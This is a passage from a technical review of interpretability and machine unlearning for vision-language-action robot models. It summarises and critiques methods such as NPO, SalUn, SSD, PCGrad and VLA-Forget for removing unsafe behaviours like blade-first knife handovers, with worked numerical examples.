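Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the layers of the action expert in which the instruction makes a difference. They used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of the model that Grant and colleagues tested, and took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations. They changed the instruction in five ways:

1. They replaced a word with a synonym.
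2. They replaced it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple".
3. They reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right".
4. They named an object that was not in the scene.
5. They removed the instruction.

For each change, they ran the model on the altered instruction but restored what one layer's attention step had produced with the original instruction. The effect of the layer is the resulting change in the model's error:

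effect = error(altered run with the layer restored) − error(altered run)

This intervention is more delicate than cross-task injection because later layers can still respond to the current image. It also requires a separate run for each layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients, much as GateProbe estimates the importance of a block. The correlation between these estimates and the direct measurements was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, so the layers that the gradient method identifies in π0.5 are uncertain.

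Reversing a direction produced the largest estimated effects in both models. In GR00T N1.7, these were concentrated in layers 3, 5 and 7. This model's action component has 32 layers and receives information from the instruction only at every fourth layer, starting with the first, which may explain the regular rise and fall in the effects. In π0.5, the largest estimates were at layer 1, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Direct measurement also found strong effects at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, which the gradient method had almost entirely missed.

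The sign of these effects is hard to interpret, so their size is more reliable. By the formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation reduced the error. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative values in the last layers as cases where the altered instruction brought the model closer to the correct movement, possibly through the Hydra effect.

Naming an absent object made little difference in either model. Grant and colleagues similarly found that changing an object's name did not detectably move π0.5's gripper. Both studies also found strong reactions to an empty instruction. Given the collapse on LIBERO-Goal, Wulff and Cangelosi go too far in describing the earlier work as showing that fine-tuned policies effectively rely on vision alone.

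The studies differ in what they count as an influence of language. Grant and colleagues mostly checked whether the robot still completed the task, while Wulff and Cangelosi measured changes in single predictions and ran no closed-loop tests. A changed word can alter the predicted movement slightly without changing the outcome. Wulff and Cangelosi also scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so if the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model correctly predicts a movement to the right, its measured error goes up. Their results therefore show that direction words affect the expert, but not that it interprets them correctly.

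### Features that do nothing and features that stop the robot

An operator might hope to stop an unwanted movement by finding a single feature in the action expert that produces it and switching that feature off. Grant and colleagues ablated single features across 15,096 concept-task pairs, and the table breaks down these ablations by model.

| Model | Pairs where ablation had no effect | Pairs where success fell by at least 50 points |
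|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | Under 10% in almost every layer |
| X-VLA | 82% | Under 10% in almost every layer |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 40% or more in most layers of the action component |
| π0.5 | 54% | 40% or more in most layers of the expert |
| SmolVLA | 28% | Under 10% in almost every layer of the expert |

Removing a single feature from the action component of π0.5 or GR00T often ruined the task, but in many other cases it changed nothing. Removing one of SmolVLA's features more often had a small effect. The models are not directly comparable, though, because the researchers again edited only the feed-forward output in SmolVLA.

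Removing a feature can make the robot fail even if the feature doesn't store the task. In one comparison on LIBERO-Object, Grant and colleagues chose two π0.5 features, one because it was linked to a concept and the other because its activity followed the arm's movements. Ablating the concept feature left success at 93%, while ablating the movement feature reduced success by 14 points. Movement features may support many tasks, so removing one to prevent an unsafe motion could also disable harmless ones.

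The effect of an ablation also depends on its timing. In GR00T, ablating features only during the early part of an attempt reduced average success from 100% to 70.3%, almost as much as ablating them throughout (69.5%). Ablating them only in the middle or only near the end reduced it to about 86%. An operator who ablates features just before a dangerous movement may therefore have much less effect than one who ablates them at the start of the attempt.

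## Removing a behaviour by retraining the weights, and why robots make it harder

Ablating a feature leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it affects the robot's behaviour only while the ablation is in place. Unlearning removes a behaviour from the model itself by changing the weights. It usually requires a forget set, which contains examples of the behaviour to remove, such as handing over a knife blade first, and a retain set, which contains examples of behaviour to keep. Ranjan and Polyzou add a boundary set of behaviours that are similar to the one being removed but must stay intact, such as handing over a spoon.

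### Retraining without the unwanted data

In exact unlearning, the engineer deletes the forget set from the training data and trains a new model from scratch, so the new model can't have learned anything from the deleted examples. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of every method that needs less compute as making the existing model behave like this retrained one.

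Retraining OpenVLA without the unwanted data would take another two weeks on 64 processors. *OpenVLA* reports that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted over 95% of the action tokens in its training data correctly, so a much shorter run would probably produce a worse robot. Few operators could repeat this for every deletion request. An exact method called SISA reduces the amount of retraining by training on separate portions of the data, but developers have to set it up before the original training. Operators also can't retrain SigLIP, DINOv2 or Llama 2 with a particular picture or text left out, because the training data for those models is not public.

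Retraining takes much less computation if the unwanted demonstrations were used only in the last stage of fine-tuning. The engineer can go back to the general model and fine-tune it on the remaining demonstrations. With a few dozen demonstrations, this is probably the first thing to try.

Retraining without certain data removes that data's influence, but the behaviour may survive. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted a random tenth of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained an image classifier on the rest. The retrained classifier still labelled 94.8% of the deleted pictures correctly, because it had learned the same classes from the remaining pictures. A robot retrained without the knife demonstrations might still hand over knives blade first if it had learned from other objects to grip whichever end is nearest. Retraining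 is therefore a good standard for removing private content, but for an unsafe motion the engineer also has to check what the robot does.

### Four approximate methods

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model and is meant to bring it close to the retrained one with far less computation. In 2026, Ranjan and Polyzou used four such methods as baselines for their work on robots: gradient ascent, which is the oldest, selective synaptic dampening (SSD, 2023), SalUn (2023) and negative preference optimisation (NPO, 2024). Researchers developed all four for models that classify images, generate images or write text.

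Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights θ in small steps of size η that raise the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L(forget)

L(forget) is the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded output y for the input x. Gradient ascent raises this loss, which has no upper limit, so training keeps changing the weights even after the model has stopped producing the recorded output. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting damage catastrophic collapse. They taught a Llama 2 chat model the biographies of 200 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove two of the biographies. The model was most like one retrained without those two after six steps, then quickly got worse. With longer training, models unlearned this way wrote gibberish. The right moment to stop varied from case to case, with no clear pattern.

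NPO uses a loss that flattens out as the model forgets:

L(NPO) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π(ref))^β)

Here π(ref) is the probability that the original model gave to the same output, and β is a setting. In effect, NPO takes the gradient ascent step for each example and multiplies it by

w = 2π^β / (π^β + π(ref)^β)

Suppose β is 1 and the original model gave an unwanted movement a probability of 0.8. At the start w is 1, so the step is the same as in gradient ascent. When the probability has fallen to 0.08, w is 0.18, and at 0.008 it is 0.02. With β = 0.1, the last two values would be 0.89 and 0.77, so the steps would stay much closer to those of gradient ascent.

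Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. When they removed 20 of the 200 authors, this was the only method that passed their test for forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. A model passed if its outputs were not statistically significantly different from those of a retrained model. This is a fairly weak criterion, because such tests can miss real differences.

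SSD takes no training steps at all. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, estimate the importance F of each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. They do this once for the forget set and once for the whole training set, then shrink the weights that matter unusually much to the forget set:

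if F(forget) > α × F(all), then θ ← θ × min(λ × F(all)/F(forget), 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0.025 if its importance is 0.4 for the forget set and 0.02 for the whole training set, because the ratio of 20 is above α. It leaves a weight with a ratio of 5 unchanged. The engineer can store F(all) for later removal requests and then discard the training data.

Foster and colleagues reason that recognising a person is a general ability, while recognising one particular person depends on specialised weights. SSD therefore seems better suited to removing private content than unsafe motions. A robot uses many of the same weights to hand over a knife blade-first as it does to hand over anything else, and the threshold α protects those shared weights from being changed.

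SalUn restricts training to the weights that affect the forget set most. It computes a mask m for each weight:

m = 1 if |∂L(forget)/∂θ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

With γ at the median, training can change half the weights. SalUn then trains those weights on the forget pictures with random wrong labels and on the retain pictures with the correct ones. On CIFAR-10 this took 2.7 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for retraining. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on deleted, remaining and new pictures, and how often an attack judged that the deleted pictures had not been used in training. When they deleted a tenth of the pictures, SalUn differed from the retrained model by an average of 1.15 percentage points across these four measures, compared with 4.12 for gradient ascent and 7.15 for plain random labelling. When they deleted half the pictures, SalUn's average difference rose to 2.65 points.

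Training on random labels is more dangerous for a robot than for an image classifier, because a robot trained to output random action tokens while holding a knife would wave the knife about. Researchers sometimes train language models to answer "I don't know" instead, but Zhang and colleagues found that these models then tend to give that answer to common-sense questions too. The nearest equivalent for a robot arm might be to stay still, and if that response spread in the same way, the arm would freeze during harmless tasks.

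Gradient ascent and NPO also need the probability of the recorded output. OpenVLA computes a probability for each action token, but a flow-matching action expert outputs only a velocity. An engineer could raise the expert's velocity error instead. Fan and colleagues similarly used an image generator's training error to decide which of its weights to edit.

### When forgetting and retaining conflict

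Many unlearning methods minimise a combined loss, L(retain) − λL(forget). If the two terms depend on the same weights, a step that improves one can make the other worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, describe a way to reduce this interference, called projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad). Two gradients a and b conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes a · b negative. PCGrad then removes the part of each gradient that works against the other:

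a′ = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

b′ = b − (a · b / ‖a‖²) a

Suppose a model has only two weights. Training should reduce both the retain loss, whose gradient is a = (1, 2), and the negated forget loss, whose gradient is b = (6, −8).

1. The product a · b is 6 − 16 = −10, so the gradients conflict.
2. Since ‖b‖² = 100, a′ = (1, 2) + 0.1 × (6, −8) = (1.6, 1.2).
3. Since ‖a‖² = 5, b′ = (6, −8) + 2 × (1, 2) = (8, −4).
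4. Training moves the weights against the sum, (9.6, −2.8), instead of the original sum, (7, −6).

The table shows the approximate effect of one step of size 0.01.

| Gradient used | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum, (7, −6) | +0.05 | +0.90 |
| PCGrad, (9.6, −2.8) | −0.04 | +0.80 |

With the original sum, the model forgets the unwanted behaviour but also gets worse at the behaviours it should keep. PCGrad reduces the forgetting by about a tenth, but it also lowers the retain loss.

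If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stalls. For example, with a = (1, 2) and b = (−2, −4), every change that helps the model forget also hurts what it should retain. Yu and colleagues expect exact opposition to be rare because each step uses a different random sample of the data. They think conflict between gradients does damage only when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step overshoots.

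*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. A more practical limitation for unlearning is that the projection protects only what the retain set contains. If the retain set has no examples of handing over scissors, PCGrad has no gradient with which to protect that skill.

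### Shared movements and compounding errors

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* that changing one behaviour of a robot can disrupt several closely linked skills. For example, a recorded handover might last 30 seconds, or 180 steps at OpenVLA's speed, with the arm turning the blade towards the person only in the last 30 steps. If the forget set contains the whole recording, gradient ascent also makes the other 150 movements less likely, although the robot needs most of them to hand over a spoon. The engineer could include only the last 30 steps, but the grip that the robot chose much earlier may have made the dangerous turn likely.

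Errors also compound in a closed loop. A language model that gives one wrong answer can still answer the next question correctly, whereas a robot that knocks over a cup has to continue with the cup on its side. The earlier estimate of 13% success over 200 steps assumed 99% reliability per step, independent errors and no recovery. With reliability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so small changes in p matter a great deal:

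| Reliability per step | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 81.9% |
| 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 99.5% | 36.7% |
| 99.0% | 13.4% |

Under these assumptions, an edit that lowers reliability from 99.9% to 99.8% per step costs 15 points of success.

Real policies can do better than this because they can correct many errors. If the arm drifts, the next image shows the drift and the policy can steer back. With errors on 1% of steps, of which the robot corrects 95%, only 0.05% of steps are fatal and success over 200 steps rises to 90%. Errors may also cluster in certain attempts. A 1% error rate means an average of two errors per attempt, but if they all occur in the hardest fifth of attempts, the other four-fifths succeed. A model that predicts eight steps at once makes only 25 predictions in 200 steps, and at 99% reliability per prediction it would succeed 78% of the time. However, if it carries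 out all eight steps before it receives a new image, it can't correct an error partway through.

Policies can also do worse, because one mistake can make the next more likely. Lee and colleagues describe robots that close the gripper before reaching the object, then continue the carrying and placing movements with the gripper empty. An edit can also cause the same error in every attempt. A robot that always fails at one essential step out of 200 never completes the task, even though it gets 99.5% of its steps right.

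Token accuracy on recorded data can stay high despite such failures. A 200-step attempt with OpenVLA contains 1,400 action tokens. Suppose an edit keeps the gripper open during the 70 steps in which it should hold the object, and changes nothing else. The model still predicts 95% of the recorded tokens correctly, but the robot never picks anything up.

A robot can also complete a task despite predicting some wrong tokens. If errors in the seven tokens of a step were independent, a model with 95% token accuracy would get all seven right in only 70% of steps. If every step with an error made the task fail, the robot would almost never finish one, yet OpenVLA often does. Most of its wrong tokens must therefore be harmless or easy to correct.

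This also makes token accuracy a poor test of forgetting. After unlearning, a model might always choose the bin next to the recorded one. Its accuracy on the forget set would be zero, but each movement would differ from the original by only about 0.2 millimetres per dimension (if the BridgeData values are in metres), and the arm could still hand over the knife blade-first.

Ranjan and Polyzou therefore measure closed-loop success and the rate of unsafe behaviour as well as token accuracy. An engineer needs both closed-loop measures, because an arm that can no longer grasp anything will never hand over a knife but will also fail at the tasks it should still do. Ranjan and Polyzou also warn that their benchmarks may not capture compounding control errors or unusual situations on real robots.

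### When an image brings the target back

A model can also appear to have forgotten something because the test leaves out the image. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied text-only unlearning to the language backbones of two image-text models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The backbones then did worse with text alone on the examples they were meant to forget. But when the researchers put them back into the full models and added the images, the models could often give the old answers again.

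The examples were memes, each a picture with a short text. In one dataset the models had to classify memes as hateful or not, and in the other they had to rate how harmful memes about Covid were on a three-level scale. Liu and colleagues sorted the memes into ten groups by the similarity of their texts and used selected groups as the forget set. They first fine-tuned each model on all the memes, so that it learned the examples they would later try to remove.

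Their method prepares the backbone so that text-only unlearning also works when the model receives an image. It has two loops:

1. The inner loop starts from the weights θ and takes four unlearning steps on text alone, which gives the weights θ(4).
2. The outer loop puts this backbone back into the full model, whose other components stay frozen. It measures forgetting and retention with images, then adjusts the starting weights:

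θ ← θ − β × dL(outer)/dθ

Here β is a step size. L(outer) depends on θ(4), so computing its derivative requires backpropagating through all four unlearning steps. Repeating this update moves θ to a starting point from which text-only unlearning has the intended effect on the full model. The method can also randomly vary the forget target, the unlearning method and the type of question, so that the starting weights suit more than one request.

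The table compares it with NPO, which Liu and colleagues trained on images and text through the full model but allowed to change only the backbone. All figures are accuracies, so lower figures in the columns for forgotten memes mean more forgetting.

| Model and dataset | Forgotten memes, text only: new method | Forgotten memes, with image: new method | Forgotten memes, with image: NPO | Retained memes, with image: new method | Retained memes, with image: NPO |
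|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, hateful memes | 9.8% | 20.8% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 52.1% |
| InternVL, hateful memes | 5.8% | 18.2% | 73.3% | 83.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen, Covid memes | 3.4% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 81.0% | 34.1% |
| InternVL, Covid memes | 4.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 23.3% |

The new method did better than NPO on both forgetting and retention in all four cases. In three of them, accuracy on the forgotten memes was still higher with the image than without it, so the method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its preparation ran for five passes while the baselines trained for one.

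Very low accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has forgotten. The hateful-meme task has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that is right in only 9.8% of cases may have learned to give the opposite answer, in which case anyone could recover most of the information by reversing its answers. Some of its outputs may also have contained no valid answer. Liu and colleagues did not train a reference model without the forget set, but such a model would probably have scored well above 50%, since the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly classified 80.8% of new memes with images.

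The new method also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the retained hateful memes by about 20 points, from 92.6% before unlearning.

Liu and colleagues also report that unlearning in the image components was unreliable, which seems to contradict Jia and colleagues' case for editing the vision encoder. But most of Liu and colleagues' figures for this experiment are identical to their figures for training the backbone through the full Qwen model. One set may be mislabelled, so the result is weak evidence against editing the encoder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the image components may limit forgetting when the information is mainly stored there. *VL-Eraser* reports that forgetting can also be incomplete because conventional methods tend to disrupt the match between images and text.

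The method worked with most new forget targets, but with Qwen and the Covid memes, accuracy on the forgotten examples rose again when the model received images. The method also worked when the researchers prepared the backbone with one unlearning method and then used another.

Liu and colleagues' first finding probably applies to robots too, although they tested no robot models and labelling a meme takes one answer instead of hundreds of movements. A robot always has a camera image, and the tests with empty prompts showed that it sometimes hardly needs the instruction. If an engineer used text alone to teach a robot's backbone to reject the words "hand over the knife", the sight of a knife and an outstretched hand might still start the handover. Engineers should therefore use images when they test whether a behaviour has been forgotten, and they should test the whole model, including the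 action expert if there is one.

The two-loop training would be harder to transfer in full. The outer loop could measure errors in predicted movements on recorded images, but this measure has the same weakness as token accuracy. Closed-loop success would be a better measure, but the method needs a loss that it can differentiate with respect to the weights, and an attempt on a physical robot does not provide one.

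## Editing the vision encoder, projector and language backbone in stages

Ranjan and Polyzou's method, VLA-Forget (April 2026), edits the vision encoder first, then the projector, then the language backbone. It edits all three because a mistake such as picking up the red cup could come from any of them.

### The three sets of examples

A removal request names a sensitive object, an unsafe motion or a wrong response to an instruction. The program uses labels, other metadata and a search for similar examples to build the forget, retain and boundary sets. Each example contains an image, an instruction and the action tokens for the recorded movement. An optional step estimates which examples influenced the behaviour most and adjusts the forget and boundary sets accordingly.

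For the main experiments, Ranjan and Polyzou divided parts of Open X-Embodiment into sets, keeping each recording whole. The forget set therefore includes the harmless movements that lead up to an unwanted one. They also used PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They added a fixed text instruction to each of up to 512 PushT examples and put 30% of these examples in the forget set.

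### Choosing which layers to edit

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, had already developed the score that VLA-Forget uses to choose layers in the vision encoder and the projector:

score = ‖g(f)‖ / (‖θ‖ + ε) × (1 − cos(g(f), g(r)))^α

Here θ is the layer's weights, g(f) is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to those weights, and g(r) is the gradient of the retain loss. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The first factor favours layers whose forget gradient is large relative to their weights. The second factor, with α = 1 in VLA-Forget, favours layers where raising the forget loss does little harm to retained behaviour.

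Suppose two layers have two weights each, and in both the weights have a total length of 10:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | (3, 4), length 5 | (0, 2), length 2 |
| Retain gradient | (4, 3), length 5 | (5, 0), length 5 |
| Cosine between them | 0.96 | 0 |
| Score | 5/10 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 2/10 × 1 = 0.2 |

Layer B gets the higher score although its forget gradient is less than half as long. Unlearning moves the weights along the forget gradient to raise the forget loss. In layer A, a step of 0.01 raises the forget loss by about 0.25 but also the retain loss by about 0.24. In layer B, the same step raises the forget loss by only 0.04 and hardly changes the retain loss, so training can take more steps there without much damage.

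For the backbone, VLA-Forget scores only the upper blocks, and by a simpler rule:

score = ‖g(f)‖ / (‖g(r)‖ + ε)

This rule doesn't account for the gradients' directions. If layers A and B were backbone blocks, A would score 5/5 = 1 and B only 2/5 = 0.4, so the program would choose the layer where forgetting does the most harm. The program uses PCGrad to handle the conflict during training, but in layer A, PCGrad would shorten both gradients from 5 to 1.4, leaving only a small update toward either goal.

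Editing only the upper blocks could also leave the source of a behaviour intact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* favours editing the layers that look up a fact, because information left in the activations may be recoverable by another route. If an early block links the word "blue" with the red cup, an edit near the output may only suppress the resulting behaviour and leave that link in place.

*RAZOR* provides some evidence for editing only a few layers. In an experiment to remove a class of pictures from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, accuracy on retained pictures was 78% after editing every layer and 89% after editing only selected layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class was about the same (51.0% and 52.5%), close to the 50% expected from guessing between two captions. Showing that the score used to select layers finds the right ones would take a comparison with randomly chosen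 layers. In Sun and colleagues' pruning experiments, a fixed rule did almost as well as a gradient score.

### Five terms in the loss

Training combines five measurements:

1. The retain error is the average of −log π(y|x) on the retain set.
2. The anchor compares the edited model's probabilities with the original's on the retain set. It uses KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
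3. The feature term is the squared difference between the edited and original models' late encoder features and projector outputs, on the retain and boundary sets.
4. The forget error is the same as the retain error, but on the forget set.
5. The mismatch is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' probabilities on the forget set.

loss = retain error + β × anchor + λ(feat) × features − λ(f) × forget error − λ(m) × mismatch

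Minimising this loss lowers the first three and raises the last two. The feature term resembles Wang and colleagues' distillation term.

The mismatch term is meant to prevent shallow forgetting. Suppose the recorded movement is in bin 174, and the original model gives that bin a probability of 0.6, the next bin 0.399 and a distant bin 0.001. An edited model could raise the forget error without limit by moving all the probability to the next bin, although the arm would make almost the same movement. The mismatch would then be only log(1/0.399) = 0.92, whereas moving all the probability to the distant bin would give log(1/0.001) = 6.9. The term therefore discourages tiny shifts, but it does so by rewarding movements that were very unlikely in the original model, which could be dangerous if the robot is holding a knife.

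Neither forgetting term rewards a correct movement. They make the robot less likely to reach for the red cup, but whether it then reaches for the blue one depends on what it learns or keeps from the retain set.

In these formulas, the boundary set appears only in the feature term, which depends on the encoder and the projector. The feature term no longer changes when training reaches the backbone, so the boundary set has no influence on that stage of the edit. If the retain set contained no spoon handovers, that skill would be unprotected in the backbone, even if the boundary set contained hundreds of them.

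### Three stages and a stopping rule

VLA-Forget trains LoRA adapters of rank 16. An operator can take them out again if the edited robot performs badly, though this also brings back the old behaviour. The stages are as follows:

1. The program trains adapters in two late layers of the vision encoder, to weaken the visual trigger.
2. It freezes those adapters and trains new ones in two projector layers, to break the link between what the camera shows and the unwanted response.
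3. It freezes both sets and trains adapters in three or four upper blocks of the backbone. It can also change the vocabulary entries of the action tokens most involved in the behaviour.

A stage ends early if the model meets set targets for forgetting and retention. If the model still hasn't forgotten enough in the last stage, the program adds the backbone block with the next highest score and continues. RAZOR also expands its selection one layer at a time, but it recalculates the scores after each round and searches for the largest step that keeps the model stable.

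The edit needs very little training. For OpenVLA, Ranjan and Polyzou list only 60 steps.

### What the six metrics measure

| Metric | Meaning | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Forget cross-entropy (FC) | Error on the recorded movements in the forget set | Higher |
| Retain score (RC) | Negative of the error on the retain set | Higher |
| Forget accuracy drop (FAD) | Original model's accuracy on the forget set minus the edited model's | Higher |
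| Retain accuracy drop (RAD) | The same difference on the retain set | Lower |
| Task success rate (TSR) | Share of attempts that complete the task | Higher |
| Safety violation rate (SVR) | Share of attempts with an unsafe or forbidden action, in tests meant to provoke one | Lower |

The first two metrics are hard to interpret because the published values do not fit the definitions. A negative cross-entropy cannot be above zero, yet the retain scores run from 50 to 94. A forget cross-entropy of 93 would mean that the model typically gave the recorded token a probability of about e⁻⁹³. Both metrics must have been rescaled, and without knowing how, readers cannot convert a three-point difference into a change in probabilities. The two accuracy drops are easier to interpret, since 0.21 means 21 percentage points.

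### Results on OpenVLA and π0-FAST

The table shows the results for OpenVLA on Open X-Embodiment.

| Method | FC | RC | FAD | RAD | TSR | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 68% | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 71% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78% | 5% |

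Gradient ascent made the model forget as much as VLA-Forget did, but the robot then failed most of its tasks. NPO came closest to VLA-Forget overall. On PushT, the success rate was 69% with VLA-Forget, 65% with NPO and 22% with gradient ascent. The order was similar on π0-FAST, where VLA-Forget had a success rate of 75% and a forgetting score of 94, compared with 72% and 89 for NPO. Both models output movements as tokens, so these experiments do not show whether VLA-Forget works on a model with a flow-matching action expert.

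Ranjan and Polyzou report that results typically varied by one to three points between random seeds. With a spread of two points and five seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. VLA-Forget's lead over NPO in the table, three points in forgetting and four in task success, is therefore about two to three standard errors. VLA-Forget also leads on all three combinations of model and dataset, so the advantage is probably real. But the three-point lead in forgetting is smaller than the 10% improvement over strong baselines claimed in the abstract.

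VLA-Forget's lead also depends on the learning rate. Ranjan and Polyzou tried seven rates for VLA-Forget and chose 5 × 10⁻⁵. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, its success rate was 71%, below NPO's, so the baselines might also improve with more tuning. But comparing the methods at similar levels of forgetting is fairer, and this still favours VLA-Forget. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, it forgot about as much as NPO (89 against 90), with the same rate of safety violations and a higher success rate (79% against 74%).

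The next table shows what happened when they left out one part of the method at a time.

| Part left out | FC | RAD | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 0.21 | 78% |
| Mismatch term | 91 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Separate stages (all components trained together) | 92 | 0.24 | 74% |
| PCGrad | 94 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Feature term | 94 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Early stopping | 95 | 0.29 | 66% |
| Retain-preservation term | 95 | 0.30 | 64% |

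Forgetting changed by at most two points in any of these tests, while task success fell by up to 14. Most of the method's components therefore appear to protect the robot's other skills. Early stopping matters more than PCGrad or the separate stages, probably because the forget error has no upper limit, as in gradient ascent.

### Editing one component at a time

Ranjan and Polyzou also applied the method to each component alone and to each pair. The table lists the results from lowest to highest task success.

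| Components edited | FC | RC | FAD | RAD | TSR | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 85 | 82 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 65% | 12% |
| Vision and language | 93 | 87 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 70% | 6% |
| Vision and projector | 88 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 72% | 10% |
| Language backbone | 90 | 88 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
| Projector | 82 | 89 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 75% | 15% |
| Projector and language | 92 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 77% | 6% |
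| All three | 93 | 91 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78% | 5% |

They conclude that unwanted behaviour is distributed across perception, alignment and the language-action layers. The table shows that editing any of the three components can remove most of a behaviour, since even the weakest edit reduced accuracy on the forget set by 75 points, but it doesn't show that each component stores the behaviour.

Suppose the strength of a robot's response to a cup is a × b × c × x, where x is the visual input and a, b and c represent the encoder, the projector and the backbone. Before fine-tuning, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the robot does not respond. Fine-tuning changes only c, from 0 to 1. An engineer can then stop the response by setting any of the three to zero, even though fine-tuning changed only c, because the information passes through all three in turn.

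Blocking it early also affects everything else that passes through. In this example, setting a to zero removes the input for every other task that uses the image. This may be why editing only the vision encoder did the most damage, with a success rate of 65%. The results would look much the same if the behaviour were stored only in the backbone, or in all three components.

A better test would start with a behaviour whose location the researchers already know. They could train the robot to pick up the red cup by updating only the backbone, then apply VLA-Forget to each component. If editing the vision encoder still removed most of the behaviour, the component table could not be used to tell where a behaviour is stored. Boglioni and colleagues, who fixed the location in this way for language models, explain that researchers who instead use an attribution method to define the true location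 measure only whether other methods agree with it.

The table is more useful for deciding what to edit. The differences between its rows show what each component adds:

| Component added | Already edited | Change in FC | Change in TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Projector | +6 | −3 |
| Vision encoder | Language | +3 | −4 |
| Vision encoder | Projector + language | +1 | +1 |
| Projector | Vision | +3 | +7 |
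| Projector | Language | +2 | +3 |
| Projector | Vision + language | 0 | +8 |
| Language backbone | Vision | +8 | +5 |
| Language backbone | Projector | +10 | +2 |
| Language backbone | Vision + projector | +5 | +6 |

Editing the backbone adds the most forgetting. Editing the vision encoder adds almost nothing once the other two components have been edited. It improves forgetting, the retain score, task success and safety violations by one point each, and the two accuracy-drop measures by 0.02 and 0.01. If these results vary between seeds as much as the main ones, a one-point difference is less than one standard error. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ changes the scores by about as much as leaving out the vision encoder. The evidence for a distributed behaviour is therefore weakest for the step from two components to three, which is the step that matters most to the case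 for the method.

The vision stage might still be worthwhile for private content, but these experiments do not test that separately.

Editing the projector as well always raised task success, and the gain was largest when the vision encoder had also been edited. The projector probably learns to convert the altered image features back into vectors that the backbone can use. Part of what Ranjan and Polyzou call cross-modal unlearning may therefore restore task performance rather than remove behaviours.

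Editing only the backbone gave the same results as NPO on five of the six metrics, and the accuracy drops on the forget set were close (0.85 and 0.83). This suggests that VLA-Forget's advantage over NPO comes mainly from editing more than the backbone, rather than from its scores or loss terms. But editing more components could also mean more training. One schedule in the paper gives the encoder and the projector 60 steps each and the backbone 90. If the single-component tests kept those numbers, the full method trained for more than twice as many steps as any of them.

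### Missing comparisons and unclear measurements

The main tables have no row for the unedited model, so they don't show how much editing changed the safety violation rate or the success rate. A violation rate of 5% would be a large improvement if the original rate was 60%, but a modest one if it was 8%. A success rate of 78% could likewise be a small or large loss, depending on the original rate.

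*RAZOR* reports scores for the original model as well as the edited ones. Ranjan and colleagues removed ten celebrities, one at a time, from LLaVA, an image-text model. The original model recognised them in 97.25% of cases, and the edited models recognised them in 2.2% on average. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, but the score on a set of perception questions fell 9%, from 1,454 to 1,319. Without the original model's scores, readers could not have seen that the damage was mostly to perception.

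The table also has no row for a model retrained without the forget set. Retraining OpenVLA from scratch would take too much compute, but the researchers could have fine-tuned it on some extra demonstrations and then tried to make it forget a few of them. A second model fine-tuned on only the others would be the reference.

Without a comparison to a model that never saw the forget set, it isn't clear that more forgetting is better. The largest accuracy drop in any Open X-Embodiment test was 95 percentage points, so the unedited model must have predicted at least 95% of the forget set correctly. VLA-Forget lowered that accuracy by 88 points, to between 7% and 12%. A model that had never seen those recordings would probably do much better, because many tasks involve reaching and lifting. VLA-Forget may have removed much more than the unwanted behaviour.

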